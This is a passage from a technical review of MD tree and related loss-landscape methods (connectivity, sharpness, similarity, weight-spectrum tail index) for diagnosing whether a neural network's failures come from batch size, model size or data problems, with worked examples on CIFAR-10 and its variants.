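If the weak class has as many training images as the others, class imbalance cannot be the explanation, and retraining without the suspect augmentation will show whether that setting is at fault. If the class is also rare, the developer needs to vary both factors by training with and without the augmentation, first with few images of the class and then with many. This is easy when the long-tailed set was made from balanced data, because the removed images are still available, but for naturally rare classes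 researchers would have to collect the extra images first.

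## Can a trained network reveal which training setting was wrong?

The methods described so far require a developer to train at least one more network to find a bad setting. That may be too expensive, and it is impossible for someone who has downloaded a trained network without its training images or any record of its settings. But training leaves traces in the weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained further classifiers to identify those settings from the weights alone. For networks with one fixed architecture, these classifiers identified five of six settings fairly well, including the optimizer and the training dataset, but not batch size.

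A batch size of 128 can be too large for one network and too small for another, so identifying a setting does not show whether it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues addressed this problem with MD tree, which uses a few measurements of a trained network to predict which fault limits its performance most. It is apparently the first method to treat diagnosis as a classification problem.

### Failure sources and room for improvement

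Zhou and colleagues consider four failure sources: an optimizer setting that is too small, an optimizer setting that is too large, too few weights, and too few training images. They compare these by room for improvement (RFI), the gain from correcting one factor alone. Let E(p, n, t) be the validation error of a network with p weights, trained on n images with optimizer setting t. Then

RFI(setting too large) = E(p, n, t) − min E(p, n, q), for q from t_min to t

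RFI(setting too small) = E(p, n, t) − min E(p, n, q), for q from t to t_max

RFI(too few weights) = E(p, n, t) − min E(q, n, t), for q from p to p_max

RFI(too few images) = E(p, n, t) − min E(p, q, t), for q from n to n_max

The limits are the smallest and largest values the developer can use. Each range includes the current value, so RFI is never negative.

Suppose a network trained with a batch size of 512 has a validation error of 20%, and retraining it in every permitted way gives these invented results:

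| Factor changed | Lowest error | RFI |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | 14% | 6 points |
| Larger batches | 19% | 1 point |
| More weights | 12% | 8 points |
| More images | 15% | 5 points |

MD tree is meant to determine whether such a network's batch size was too large or too small, and whether model size or the optimizer setting is the worse problem. Here the difference in RFI for batch size is 6 − 1 = 5 points, so the batch size was too large. The RFI for weights is 8 and the larger of the two RFIs for batch size is 6, so model size is the worse problem. If the developer could afford only a slightly larger network, with an error of 15%, the RFI for weights would fall to 5 and batch size would be the worse problem. The correct diagnosis therefore depends on the developer's budget as well as on the network.

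Calculating RFI requires training many networks. Zhou and colleagues do this to label the examples they use to train and test MD tree. The finished tree is supposed to predict the same labels for a new network without any retraining.

### What MD tree measures

Training error is the simplest of the four measurements. The other three describe the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of the weights.

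Mode connectivity is a measure of whether a path of low error joins two networks trained with the same settings but different seeds. If their weights are θ and θ′, the path is the curve

γ(s) = (1 − s)² θ + 2s(1 − s) φ + s² θ′

As s goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from one network to the other, bending towards a third set of weights, φ. Researchers train φ to make the error along the curve as low as possible, which takes 50 epochs in MD tree. They then find the point on the curve whose error differs most from the average of the two ends. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) define

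connectivity = average error of the two ends − error at that point

(This Yang is not the lead researcher of *Change is Hard*.) If the networks at the two ends of the path have training errors of 4% and 6% and the error on the path reaches 25%, connectivity is −20 points, which means a barrier separates the two networks. A value near zero means there is no barrier. A positive value means the path passes through networks with lower training error than the ones at its ends, so training stopped short of a good solution.

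The formula that Zhou and colleagues print leaves out the two ends and uses only the negative of the error at the chosen point, which is −25 in the example. The difference matters most for poorly trained networks. If both ends have an error of 20% and the path dips to 12%, connectivity is +8 by the original definition but −12 by the printed formula. MD tree's threshold for poor connectivity is −10 before any learning, so with that formula these networks would initially count as poorly connected. The printed formula also partly repeats the training error.

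Sharpness describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. MD tree uses the trace of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. The trace is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, one for each weight. For example, if a network had two weights and a loss of 3w₁² + 0.5w₂², the second derivatives would be 6 and 1 and the trace would be 7. Randomly changing each weight, with a standard deviation of σ, raises the loss at a minimum by about

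½ × σ² × trace

on average, which is 0.035 in the example when σ = 0.1. The Hessian of a real network is far too large to write out, but its trace is the average of vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. Zhou and colleagues average up to 100 such vectors, each of which takes about as much computing as one calculation of the gradient.

Similarity is a measure of how alike the outputs of two networks are. It also uses two networks with the same settings and different seeds. For each network, researchers make a table showing how alike its outputs are for every pair of images in a sample. They then compare the tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

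similarity = C(F, F′) / √(C(F, F) × C(F′, F′))

F and F′ are the outputs of the two networks. C centres their tables, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 means the tables have the same pattern. Yang and colleagues compare the networks on blended pairs of training images, because networks that fit every training image perfectly would look similar on the originals whatever else they had learned.

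These measurements help with diagnosis because different faults tend to change different measurements. Yang and colleagues trained thousands of networks, varying mainly width (which determines the number of weights) and batch size. Smaller batches make each update noisier, because fewer images give a rougher estimate of the slope for the whole training set. The networks fell into regions with fairly sharp boundaries. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) later named these regions, and the table uses those names.

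| | Barrier between networks | No barrier |
|---|---|---|
| High training loss, sharp | Underfitted and undersized | Underfitted |
| Low training loss, flat | Undersized | Well trained if outputs are similar, overfitted if not |

### From measurements to a diagnosis

MD tree is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests in which each result determines the next test. Zhou and colleagues decided in advance that the tree would split networks first by training error, then by connectivity, and finally by sharpness or similarity. Only the thresholds come from the training examples. An algorithm sets them one at a time, from the top down, to classify as many examples correctly as possible. The two questions use different branches of the full tree. A network with poor connectivity and high sharpness, for example, may be diagnosed as having had too large a batch size.

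Zhou and colleagues illustrate the second question with two networks, A and B. Network A has a training error of 17.68% and a validation error of 28.00%. Network B also has a high training error, and its validation error is 24.19%. Both underfit, and their errors alone don't show that they need different fixes. MD tree attributes A's failure to model size because A is poorly connected, and B's to the optimizer setting because B is well connected. Their RFIs also indicate that A would improve more with extra weights, and B with a better batch size.

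In another pair, networks C and D both overfit. C is at a sharper minimum and would gain more from a better optimizer setting, while D is less similar to its copies and would gain more from extra images. These cases show how the method works, but four chosen networks are weak evidence of how often it is right.

### How often the diagnosis is correct

For a larger test, Zhou and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 13 widths, 13 batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and ten amounts of data from 10% to 100% of the training set. This gives 13 × 13 × 10 = 1,690 configurations, each with five seeds. They set the tree's thresholds using networks from this collection and tested it on a second collection with the same 1,690 configurations, in which 10% of the training labels were wrong. (The next section covers further tests on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10-LT and vision transformers.)

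| Question | Networks used to set the thresholds | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size too large or too small? | 12 configurations | 76.64% |
| | 96 configurations | 87.7% |
| | At most 5,000 training images | 75.90% |
| | At most 10,000 weights | 82.56% |
| | At most 100,000 weights | 91.28% |
| Model size or batch size worse? | 160 configurations | 74.11% |
| | At most 5,000 training images | 78.17% |

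An ordinary decision tree given training and validation errors and losses was less accurate than MD tree by 14.88 points on the first question (with 96 configurations) and 18.31 points on the second (with 160). Its accuracy was about 73% on the first and 56% on the second, where guessing would get 50%. Using a fixed order of splits also helped when examples were scarce. With only 12 examples, MD tree was 12.71 points more accurate than an ordinary tree that used the same landscape measurements.

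The wrong labels in the test collection probably put the validation method at a disadvantage. They raise errors whatever the fault, so a threshold that separates two faults among cleanly trained networks may not separate them among networks trained with wrong labels. This is a fair test of whether a diagnosis carries over to new data, but the gap might be smaller for a developer whose example networks were trained on similar data.

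The results for small networks matter most in practice. The tree's accuracy rose from 82.82% to 91.28% when its examples first included networks with about 100,000 weights. The largest networks in the test had 44.66 million weights, over 400 times as many as the largest of those examples. Zhou and colleagues explain that smaller networks nearly always have poor connectivity, so they give the tree no examples of good connectivity.

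### What a correct diagnosis is worth

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when a developer follows the diagnosis. They changed the suspected factor either by one step, such as from one batch size to the next in the list, or by whatever amount worked best in the chosen direction. The table gives the average accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 in percentage points.

| Basis for the choice | Batch size, one step | Batch size, best step | Model size or batch size, best step |
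|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.92 | 3.50 | 5.03 |
| Validation metrics | 1.24 | 4.63 | 6.33 |
| MD tree | 1.34 | 5.52 | 8.10 |
| Always correct | 1.48 | 5.83 | 8.83 |

For batch size with the best step, a perfect diagnosis beats a random choice by 2.33 points. MD tree beats a random choice by 2.02 points, or 87% of that advantage. A method with 87.7% accuracy would get only about 75% of the advantage if its mistakes were spread evenly across networks, because a random choice is right half the time. MD tree's mistakes must therefore fall mostly on networks for which the choice of direction makes little difference.

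To get these gains, the developer also has to know how far to change the setting, which MD tree does not indicate. If the developer changes the setting by a single step, MD tree's advantage over validation metrics is only 0.10 points, about as large as the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

### The missing second network

MD tree is meant for people who do not know how a network was trained and cannot retrain it. But measuring connectivity and similarity requires a second network trained with the same configuration. Someone who has downloaded one network usually does not have a second one and cannot train it without knowing the configuration. They may also lack the training images, which they would need to measure training error and sharpness.

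A developer who knows the configuration can train a second network, but this takes away much of the time saved. Zhou and colleagues report that measuring connectivity adds 7% to training time and measuring sharpness adds 0.2%, but these percentages compare 1,233 and 43 seconds with the 17,492 seconds needed to train five networks. Training one network takes about 3,500 seconds, so measuring connectivity adds 35% to that, and training the second network adds another 100%. In roughly the same time, the developer could train one network with a smaller batch size and see whether it does better. A single comparison can mislead, as the results on random seeds show, and this one would not test model size, but it changes the suspected cause directly instead of inferring it from a pattern.

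Setting the thresholds takes more computation. Each example is a configuration with five networks, so 96 examples require 480 networks. Anyone who can train the large network at 13 batch sizes can find the best batch size without MD tree. The method makes most sense when a developer sets the thresholds with many small networks and then applies them to a large one.

One network may be enough to estimate the missing measurements. Schürholt and colleagues calculated simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, and used them to predict the landscape measurements of ResNet-18 networks. The table shows R² for networks not used to fit the predictions.

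| | Connectivity | Similarity | Sharpness (log of the trace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.93 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than using the average for every network, so connectivity estimates failed badly on CIFAR-100. Sharpness was more predictable, but it is also the one landscape measurement that never needed a second network. The researchers describe this as a small pilot experiment, and each predictor still requires a collection of networks trained on similar data. (A later section covers methods that use the spectra of the weights instead.)

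### Does "batch size" mean batch size?

Zhou and colleagues write of optimizer settings in general, but batch size is the only one they varied in their main collections. Many other settings affect training in a similar way. As a rough rule, the noise in training depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a network trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 1,024 should have about as much noise as one trained with a learning rate of 0.0125 and batches of 128. If both have too little noise, MD tree may diagnose too large a batch size in each. That would be correct for the first network, but the second network's developer might prefer to say that the learning rate was too low.

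This ambiguity may be harmless, since raising the learning rate and reducing the batch size may be equally good remedies. Yang and colleagues found similar regions when they varied the learning rate or weight decay instead of the batch size. Schürholt and colleagues report that networks in the same region have similar properties whichever setting put them there. MD tree's diagnosis seems safer to read as "too much noise" or "too little noise" than as a finding about one setting.

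Larger batches also mean fewer weight updates per epoch. Wherever Zhou and colleagues state the number of epochs for a set of networks, they use the same number for every batch size. Some networks whose batches were "too large" might therefore have needed only longer training.

The learning-rate schedule could also matter. Most of MD tree's networks come from the standard experiments of Yang and colleagues, which kept the learning rate constant throughout training. Most developers reduce it as training goes on. Yang and colleagues found the same regions when they reduced the learning rate during training, but in the ResNets of Schürholt and colleagues, doing so weakened the effect of batch size and enlarged the well-trained region. A fault with a weaker effect is presumably harder to detect, though it also lowers accuracy less.

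MD tree can only diagnose the factors on its list, so if a developer forgot to use augmentation, it would still have to attribute the failure to one of those factors. It also cannot classify a setting as correct, so it would diagnose even the ideal batch size as "too large" or "too small". One batch size was best for each of the 130 combinations of width and data amount, but Zhou and colleagues excluded those 130 configurations from training and testing because they were too few to form a third class.

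### The debate over sharpness

Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. The loss surface shifts slightly between training images and new ones, which should barely change the loss at a flat minimum. Networks trained with large batches often end up at sharper minima and make more errors, which fits this idea.

One objection to the ordinary Hessian trace, which MD tree uses, is that it can change when the network's outputs do not. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, its output depends only on the product uv, but the trace at a minimum is proportional to u² + v². This sum is 2 when u = v = 1 and about 100 when u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the outputs are identical. Adaptive sharpness avoids the problem by scaling the change in each weight to the size of that weight. In the example, this multiplies each curvature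 by the square of its weight, which gives v²u² + u²v² = 2 in both cases.

Even the corrected measure predicts accuracy poorly. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, however, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. For the vision transformers, the correlation was −0.68 with one version, meaning that sharper networks tended to be more accurate.

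They found no support for the usual view in larger networks either. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. Nearly all had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The flatter versions consistently made more errors on shifted test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch. High learning rates during fine-tuning tended to produce flat minima but also damaged the pretrained features, which had been more robust to shift.

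Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness mainly reflects training settings such as the learning rate, which may help accuracy in one case and harm it in another. This seriously limits the use of sharpness for predicting accuracy but partly helps with diagnosis, because working out a setting requires a measurement that varies with it. To decide whether the setting was too high or too low, a developer must also know how sharp a well-trained network of the same kind should be.

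MD tree learns its sharpness threshold from example networks, which in its main collections vary only in width, batch size and amount of data. The threshold may therefore fail for networks that differ in other ways, such as augmentation. Suppose the best batch size gives a sharpness of 1,000 without augmentation and 3,000 with it (invented figures). A tree trained on networks without augmentation could then misdiagnose a well-configured network with augmentation as having too large a batch size, because its sharpness is above the threshold. This is a realistic worry because sharpness in the ResNet results was informative only among networks with the same augmentation.

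Andriushchenko and colleagues also avoided comparing networks with different widths or training labels, because these have different loss landscapes. MD tree makes both comparisons, and its accuracy suggests that this can work in practice, at least after the tree has separated networks by training error and connectivity. Yang and colleagues found a reason to separate them first. With noisy labels, some poorly connected networks at flat minima were less accurate than sharper ones, so sharpness alone would have ranked them wrongly. Sharpness may not be essential to the tree, since Zhou and colleagues got about equally good results for batch size when they replaced it with similarity.

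Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, can also fail to reveal the batch size. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness depended strongly on batch size in a network trained with squared error. When the same kind of network was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness peaked at about 95 and then fell to about 15 at every batch size. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes, its curvature with respect to the network's score is P(1 − P), where P is that probability. This is 0.09 when P is 0.9 but only 0.001 when P is 0.999, so a network that becomes very confident on its training images also has very low sharpness. The experiment used a small dataset, which makes such confidence easy to reach. On CIFAR-10, however, Yang and colleagues found greater sharpness with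 large batches when they reduced the learning rate during training.

Outside image classification, sharpness can mean the opposite of what it usually does. In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied similar measurements to networks that solve physics equations. In some of these networks, sharpness rose steeply as the training loss fell towards zero. Others stayed in flat regions with a high loss because the gradient gave the optimizer too little information to make progress. Wang and colleagues contrast these landscapes with the much smoother one of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so their results do not undermine MD tree on the networks it was built for, but they suggest that a threshold needs retesting before use on a very different kind of network.

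### Does poor connectivity mean that a network is too small?

MD tree uses connectivity to separate model size from optimizer settings, but a measured barrier may only mean that the search missed a better path. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) uses a newer search method to find a low-loss path between two minima that were deliberately made sharp by training with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. MD tree's curve can bend towards only one intermediate set of weights, so a better search might find paths between networks that it now counts as poorly connected. The thresholds would then have to change.

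Connectivity also depends on the training data. Yang and colleagues found that it worsened as they added training images, even though test accuracy improved, and that restoring it required wider networks. Diagnosing such a network as "too small" may still be reasonable, because it is small for the amount of data. In *LossLens* (2024), a tool that displays landscape measurements for people to inspect, vision transformers trained on corrupted CIFAR-10 images appeared better connected than transformers of the same design trained on clean ones.

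Wrong labels are harder to diagnose. Yang and colleagues found that connectivity also worsened as the share of wrong training labels grew, while sharpness hardly changed. A tree that learned its thresholds from clean data could therefore misclassify a network trained on badly labelled images as too small. This may have happened in MD tree's own test, since Zhou and colleagues suggest that label noise could explain some of its mistakes on the second question. Correcting the labels might help such a network more than adding weights, but MD tree cannot diagnose wrong labels because they are not one of its four failure sources.

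## Does MD tree's diagnosis still work with shifted tests and imbalanced training?

MD tree takes its thresholds from example networks, so it could fail on a network whose data have a fault that the examples' data lack. Zhou and colleagues tested this with shifted test images and with imbalanced training data. For comparison, they also tested vision transformers, whose architecture differs from that of the examples. In all three tests, they took the thresholds from ResNet-18 networks trained on ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10 images and used MD tree only to diagnose whether a network's batch size was too large or too small.

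| | Shifted test | Imbalanced training | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks to diagnose | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
| Training images | CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels | CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Test images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Configurations | Drawn from 1,690 | 7 widths × 8 batch sizes = 56 | 7 widths × 8 batch sizes = 56 |
| Seeds for each | 5 | 3 | 3 |
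| Epochs | Up to 150 | 50 | 150 |

For the shifted test, Zhou and colleagues reused the networks from their main test but changed the definition of a correct diagnosis. They calculated room for improvement (RFI) from accuracy on the corrupted images, so a batch size counted as too large if a smaller one gave the best accuracy on those images.

### Why validation errors misled the baseline

MD tree was more accurate than two baselines in each test. One baseline was an ordinary decision tree that used training and validation errors and losses, and the other used the network's width and number of training images. Zhou and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves on a graph, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the advantage. The instructions with their code list commands for the main tests but not for these three.

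The validation baseline did badly because the errors of the new networks were in a different range. Most of the ordinary networks had validation errors below 25%, while most of the imbalanced ones had errors above it. In an invented example, ordinary networks of one width have an error of 28% with a batch size of 16 and 22% with a batch size of 1,024, and the best size lies between them. A tree could learn that an error above 25% means the batches were too small. If imbalance adds 12 points to both errors, they become 40% and 34%, and the tree diagnoses both batch sizes as too small, even though 1,024 is too large. The errors still rank the two networks correctly, but the threshold is too low. A developer could work out how far to move it from many imbalanced networks, but not from only one.

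Imbalance was probably not the only reason for the high errors, because Cao and colleagues' ResNet-32 did much better at the same imbalance ratio. Narrow networks and plain, short training presumably contributed too.

The landscape thresholds carried over better. Zhou and colleagues show the tree they used for each test:

| | Shifted test | Imbalanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.145% | 0.38% |
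| Connectivity | −4.42 | −4.38 |
| Sharpness (apparently on a log scale) | 6.14 | 6.06 |

Both trees learned from balanced data, but the second tree's thresholds also separated most networks trained on imbalanced data with large batches from those trained with small ones. For example, when a network is poorly connected, the tree diagnoses its batch size as "too large" if sharpness is high and "too small" if sharpness is low.

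### The shifted test changes only the correct answers

MD tree does not use test images. Yang and colleagues, who developed this combination of measurements, point out that connectivity and similarity require only the trained networks and their training data, and the same is true of training error and sharpness. Testing a network on CIFAR-10-C therefore does not change any of MD tree's inputs, so a tree with the same thresholds must give the same diagnosis. The tree used in the shifted test has the same thresholds as the one Zhou and colleagues show for their main test.

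The shifted test can therefore give a different result only if the correct diagnoses change. These depend only on whether a network's batch size is above or below the best one.

Suppose the best batch size is 64 for clean images and 92, the next size in the list, for corrupted ones. Zhou and colleagues exclude networks that already have the best size, so 64 has no label in the clean test and 92 has none in the corrupted test. The other 11 sizes keep the same label. If the best size for corrupted images is instead 180, three steps from 64, the labels of the two sizes in between (92 and 128) change from "too large" to "too small". In general, moving the best size by k steps changes k − 1 of the 11 labels, so the test would barely detect a small difference between the best settings for clean and corrupted images.

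For networks with a label in both tests, the effect on MD tree's accuracy is

new accuracy = old accuracy − f × (2r − 1)

where f is the share of labels that change and r is the share of those networks that the tree originally diagnosed correctly. If two of 11 labels change and r is 0.6, accuracy falls by about 3.6 points. If r is 1, it falls by 18 points. The smaller figure seems more realistic, because the labels that change belong to batch sizes near the best one, where the tree is probably least reliable.

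Zhou and colleagues observe that their networks generally have the same failure source on clean and corrupted images, and connect this with the finding of Miller and colleagues that ID and OOD accuracy tend to rise together. If OOD accuracy always rose with ID accuracy, the same batch size would be best for both. However, Zhou and colleagues compare networks trained with correct labels and tested on clean images with networks trained with some wrong labels and tested on corrupted images. A more direct check would be to test the same networks on both sets of images and count how many change failure source.

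The agreement may also depend on the corruption. In Miller and colleagues' results, ID accuracy predicted accuracy under fog much better than it predicted accuracy under Gaussian noise, so the best batch size for noisy images could be quite different from the best for clean images. Averaging over all the corruptions would partly hide this difference.

Wrong training labels are another reason for caution. Sanyal and colleagues showed that memorising them can reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Some of the networks in the shifted test probably memorised their wrong labels, but the observed agreement suggests that CIFAR-10-C does not usually cause this reversal.

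Training settings that give the best ordinary accuracy are sometimes worse for other purposes. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xiong reports that newer training recipes for a widely used collection of networks raised in-distribution accuracy but worsened out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an image is unlike the training data. Xiong traces the problem to certain augmentations. Detection is a different task from classifying corrupted images, but the example shows why a diagnosis based on ordinary accuracy may not suit every use of a network.

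The shifted test was also harder for the validation baseline than for MD tree, because the baseline's inputs included errors on corrupted images while its thresholds came from errors on clean ones. A developer who still had clean validation images could have used those instead, and the baseline's diagnoses would then have stayed the same too. MD tree's advantage in this test therefore matters most to developers whose only labelled images outside the training set are shifted.

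### How demanding was the imbalanced test?

The imbalanced test is more informative about MD tree itself, because the networks are new and their training data affect every measurement. But the test is small. If one batch size is best at each of the seven widths, excluding those seven configurations leaves 49, so each mistake changes the accuracy by about two percentage points.

The result also depends on how many of these networks had batches that were too large. Zhou and colleagues used batch sizes doubling from 8 to 1,024. If 64 were the best size at every width, a method that always answered "too large" would be right 57% of the time. If 16 were the best size, it would be right 86% of the time. An accuracy of 85% would be much better than always giving that answer in the first case, but slightly worse in the second. The published accuracies do not come with the share of networks whose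 batches were too large.

There is some reason to expect small batches to do best here, because large batches allow few weight updates in such short training. CIFAR-10-LT has about 20,400 images at an imbalance ratio of 10, so 50 epochs with a batch size of 1,024 give only about 1,000 updates, compared with up to 7,350 for a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. As in the main tests, longer training might therefore help some of the networks whose batches were "too large".

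CIFAR-10-LT has less than half as many training images as CIFAR-10, and too few training images is one of the failure sources MD tree diagnoses. This makes it hard to say what the test shows about imbalance. Zhou and colleagues also built a version of the tree that chooses between too little data and a poor batch size. It was about 10 points more accurate than the validation baseline on networks trained with balanced data, but they did not report using it on CIFAR-10-LT.

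Many of the balanced networks needed as a control already exist. The main collections include networks trained on 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 images, which is almost exactly the size of CIFAR-10-LT. They also cover all seven widths and every batch size in the imbalanced test except 8, so 49 of the 56 imbalanced configurations have a roughly balanced counterpart with the same width and batch size. However, the balanced networks could train for up to 150 epochs. Retraining them for 50 would show whether MD tree does worse on imbalanced data than on an equally small balanced set.

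A ratio of 10 is also mild, as the smallest class still has 500 images, and many studies use a ratio of 100. In Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' experiments, small batches did best under greater imbalance, so at a higher ratio the best batch size may differ more from the best size for balanced data. A sharpness threshold learned from networks trained on balanced data would stay the same. For example, if the best batch size fell from 128 to 32, a batch size of 64 would change from "too small" to "too large", but the network's sharpness might still be below the threshold for "too large".

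### Vision transformers and the sharpness threshold

Vision transformers also had much higher errors than the ResNets, because they are hard to train from scratch on a small dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that all the transformers fell into the two poorly connected groups that the tree separates by sharpness. For these networks, MD tree was therefore equivalent to a single sharpness threshold.

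Sharpness predicted transformers' accuracy poorly in experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, but it can evidently still reflect the batch size used to train them. As with the imbalanced networks, it would help to know how often "too large" was the correct answer.

Corrupted test images, imbalanced training data and the switch to transformers all raised validation error, although the transformer test involved no data fault. A developer therefore cannot infer from an unusually high validation error that the data are to blame.

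### Surviving a data problem and identifying one

These tests support only the claim that MD tree's diagnosis of batch size can remain correct when the data also has a problem. They do not show that MD tree can identify the data problem, since its possible answers do not include distribution shift or class imbalance.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a network misclassifies 40% of foggy images. A smaller batch size would reduce this to 37%, while adding foggy training images would reduce it to 22%. A diagnosis of "batch size too large" would count as correct in the shifted test, but a developer who followed it would reduce the error rate by three percentage points and miss the 18-point reduction from adding foggy images.

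A diagnosis of batch size that is robust to a data problem should stay the same when the problem is introduced, as long as the best batch size has not changed. But to identify the problem, some part of the diagnosis has to change. A single method could do both by diagnosing settings and data problems separately, but MD tree diagnoses only batch size, model size and the amount of data.

No choice of thresholds would let MD tree detect distribution shift. If one clinic uses a network on clear images and another uses the same network on blurred ones, all four of MD tree's measurements are the same in both clinics. Any method that relies on them alone must therefore give both clinics the same diagnosis, even if only the second has a shift.

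Imbalance could affect the measurements, because they come from the imbalanced training set. But each measurement combines all the classes, so common classes can hide the effects on rare ones. With the threshold of 0.38%, a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT can misclassify 77 of its training images and still count as having fitted them. If all 77 belonged to the smallest class, that class's training error would be 15%.

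Sharpness has the same weakness. The training loss is an average over images, so, leaving aside weight decay, its Hessian trace is a weighted average over classes:

trace = π₁ × trace₁ + … + π_K × trace_K

where π_k is the share of training images in class k and trace_k is the trace for that class alone. The smallest class in CIFAR-10-LT makes up 2.4% of the images. If every class started with the same trace and this one became ten times as sharp, the overall trace would rise by only about 22%. A slightly larger batch size might have the same effect.

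Measuring each group of classes separately might reveal more. *Reframing Long Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (Chen, 2026) treats groups of classes separately during training. One component of the method preserves what the network has learned about each group, and another searches for flatter minima. The method improved results on four benchmarks, which is evidence that each group's loss landscape matters for accuracy. However, it is designed to train better networks, not to diagnose existing ones.

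Yang and colleagues treat poor connectivity as a possible sign of low-quality data, but the low-quality data in their experiments had wrong labels. They did not vary the balance between classes.

### Extending room for improvement to data faults

The definition of RFI could be extended to data faults, although Zhou and colleagues do not do this. What follows is an inference from their definitions. Let E(p, n, t, ρ, s) be the error of a network with p weights, trained on n images with optimizer setting t, where ρ is the imbalance ratio and s is the share of training images that resemble the shifted test images. Then

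RFI(imbalance) = E(p, n, t, ρ, s) − min E(p, n, t, r, s), for r from 1 to ρ

RFI(missing shifted images) = E(p, n, t, ρ, s) − min E(p, n, t, ρ, q), for q from s to s_max

Here s_max is the largest share the developer can obtain. Both formulas keep the total number of images fixed, as in the earlier comparison of CIFAR-10-LT with a small balanced set.

The choice of images for measuring E matters more here than in the original definition. Adding foggy training images may help a lot on foggy test images but not at all on clear ones. Rebalancing may help on a balanced test set but not on one with the same long tail as the training set. The developer should therefore measure E on images like those the classifier will be used on.

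The original definition also leaves an ambiguity about "more images", because it does not specify which classes they come from. This hardly matters for balanced data, but it does for a long-tailed set. Suppose a network trained on such a set misclassifies 30% of balanced test images, and retraining gives these results (also invented):

| Change | Lowest error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | 27% | 3 points |
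| More images in the same class proportions | 26% | 4 points |
| The same number of images, divided evenly | 22% | 8 points |
| More images, divided evenly | 17% | 13 points |

By the extended definition, imbalance is the failure source, with an RFI of 8 points. Restoring the images removed from CIFAR-10 would raise accuracy by 13 points, but it would correct both the imbalance and the shortage of images. Counting all 13 points as the RFI for "too few images" would therefore hide the effect of imbalance. Showing the existing images from the rare classes more often is a different remedy, because it adds no new information about what those classes look like.

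A smaller gain can be the better choice if it takes far fewer resources. *Why do landscape diagnostics matter?* treats diagnosis as a decision about whether to spend a budget on more data, a larger model or more careful tuning. In the example, gaining three points from a smaller batch size might take one more training run, while gaining eight from better balance might take months of collecting rare images. A developer could divide each gain by the resources it requires, or set the limits in the formulas to what the budget allows.

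To predict these new quantities without retraining, a tree would need example networks that also varied in imbalance and in the share of shifted images. Training the imbalanced test's 56 configurations at four imbalance ratios with three seeds each would already require 672 networks. To account for imbalance, the developer could add each class's training error and sharpness to the tree's measurements. To account for shift, the tree would need at least one measurement from the new images, such as how much the network's outputs or features on them differ from those on the training images.

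## Do other diagnostic tools tell data faults from training faults?

Wrong training labels are a data fault that MD tree cannot diagnose. The tail index, a single number computed from a network's weights, may be able to detect them. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, found that the index closely tracked the accuracy lost to wrong labels but poorly tracked the accuracy lost to training settings.

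### The tail index of a weight matrix

The weights of one layer form a matrix W with m rows and n columns. Loftus calculates the eigenvalues of the square matrix

S = (1/m) × WᵀW

Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer responds to inputs in a particular direction. Before training, the weights are random and nearly all the eigenvalues lie in a range that random matrix theory predicts:

σ²(1 − √(n/m))² to σ²(1 + √(n/m))²

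where σ² is the variance of the weights. Training pushes some eigenvalues above this range.

The tail index α describes how quickly the large eigenvalues thin out. If the tail follows a power law, the share of eigenvalues above λ falls in proportion to λ^(−α), so a low α means that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Loftus estimates α from the largest 10% of eigenvalues with the Hill estimator, whose standard form is

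α = 1 / [average of log(λᵢ/λ₀)]

where λ₀ is the cutoff for the largest 10%. For example, if three eigenvalues are 1.5, 2 and 4 times the cutoff, α is about 1.2. If they are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 times the cutoff, α is about 5.6.

Wrong labels should raise α. A network that sorts digits by shape needs strong responses in only a few directions. Memorising random labels takes many directions, because the network has to store something separate for each image. Loftus trained small networks on MNIST until they fitted over 99% of the training labels. With correct labels, 6.4% of the first layer's eigenvalues lay above the random range and α was 2.1. With shuffled labels, 76% lay above it and α was 3.5.

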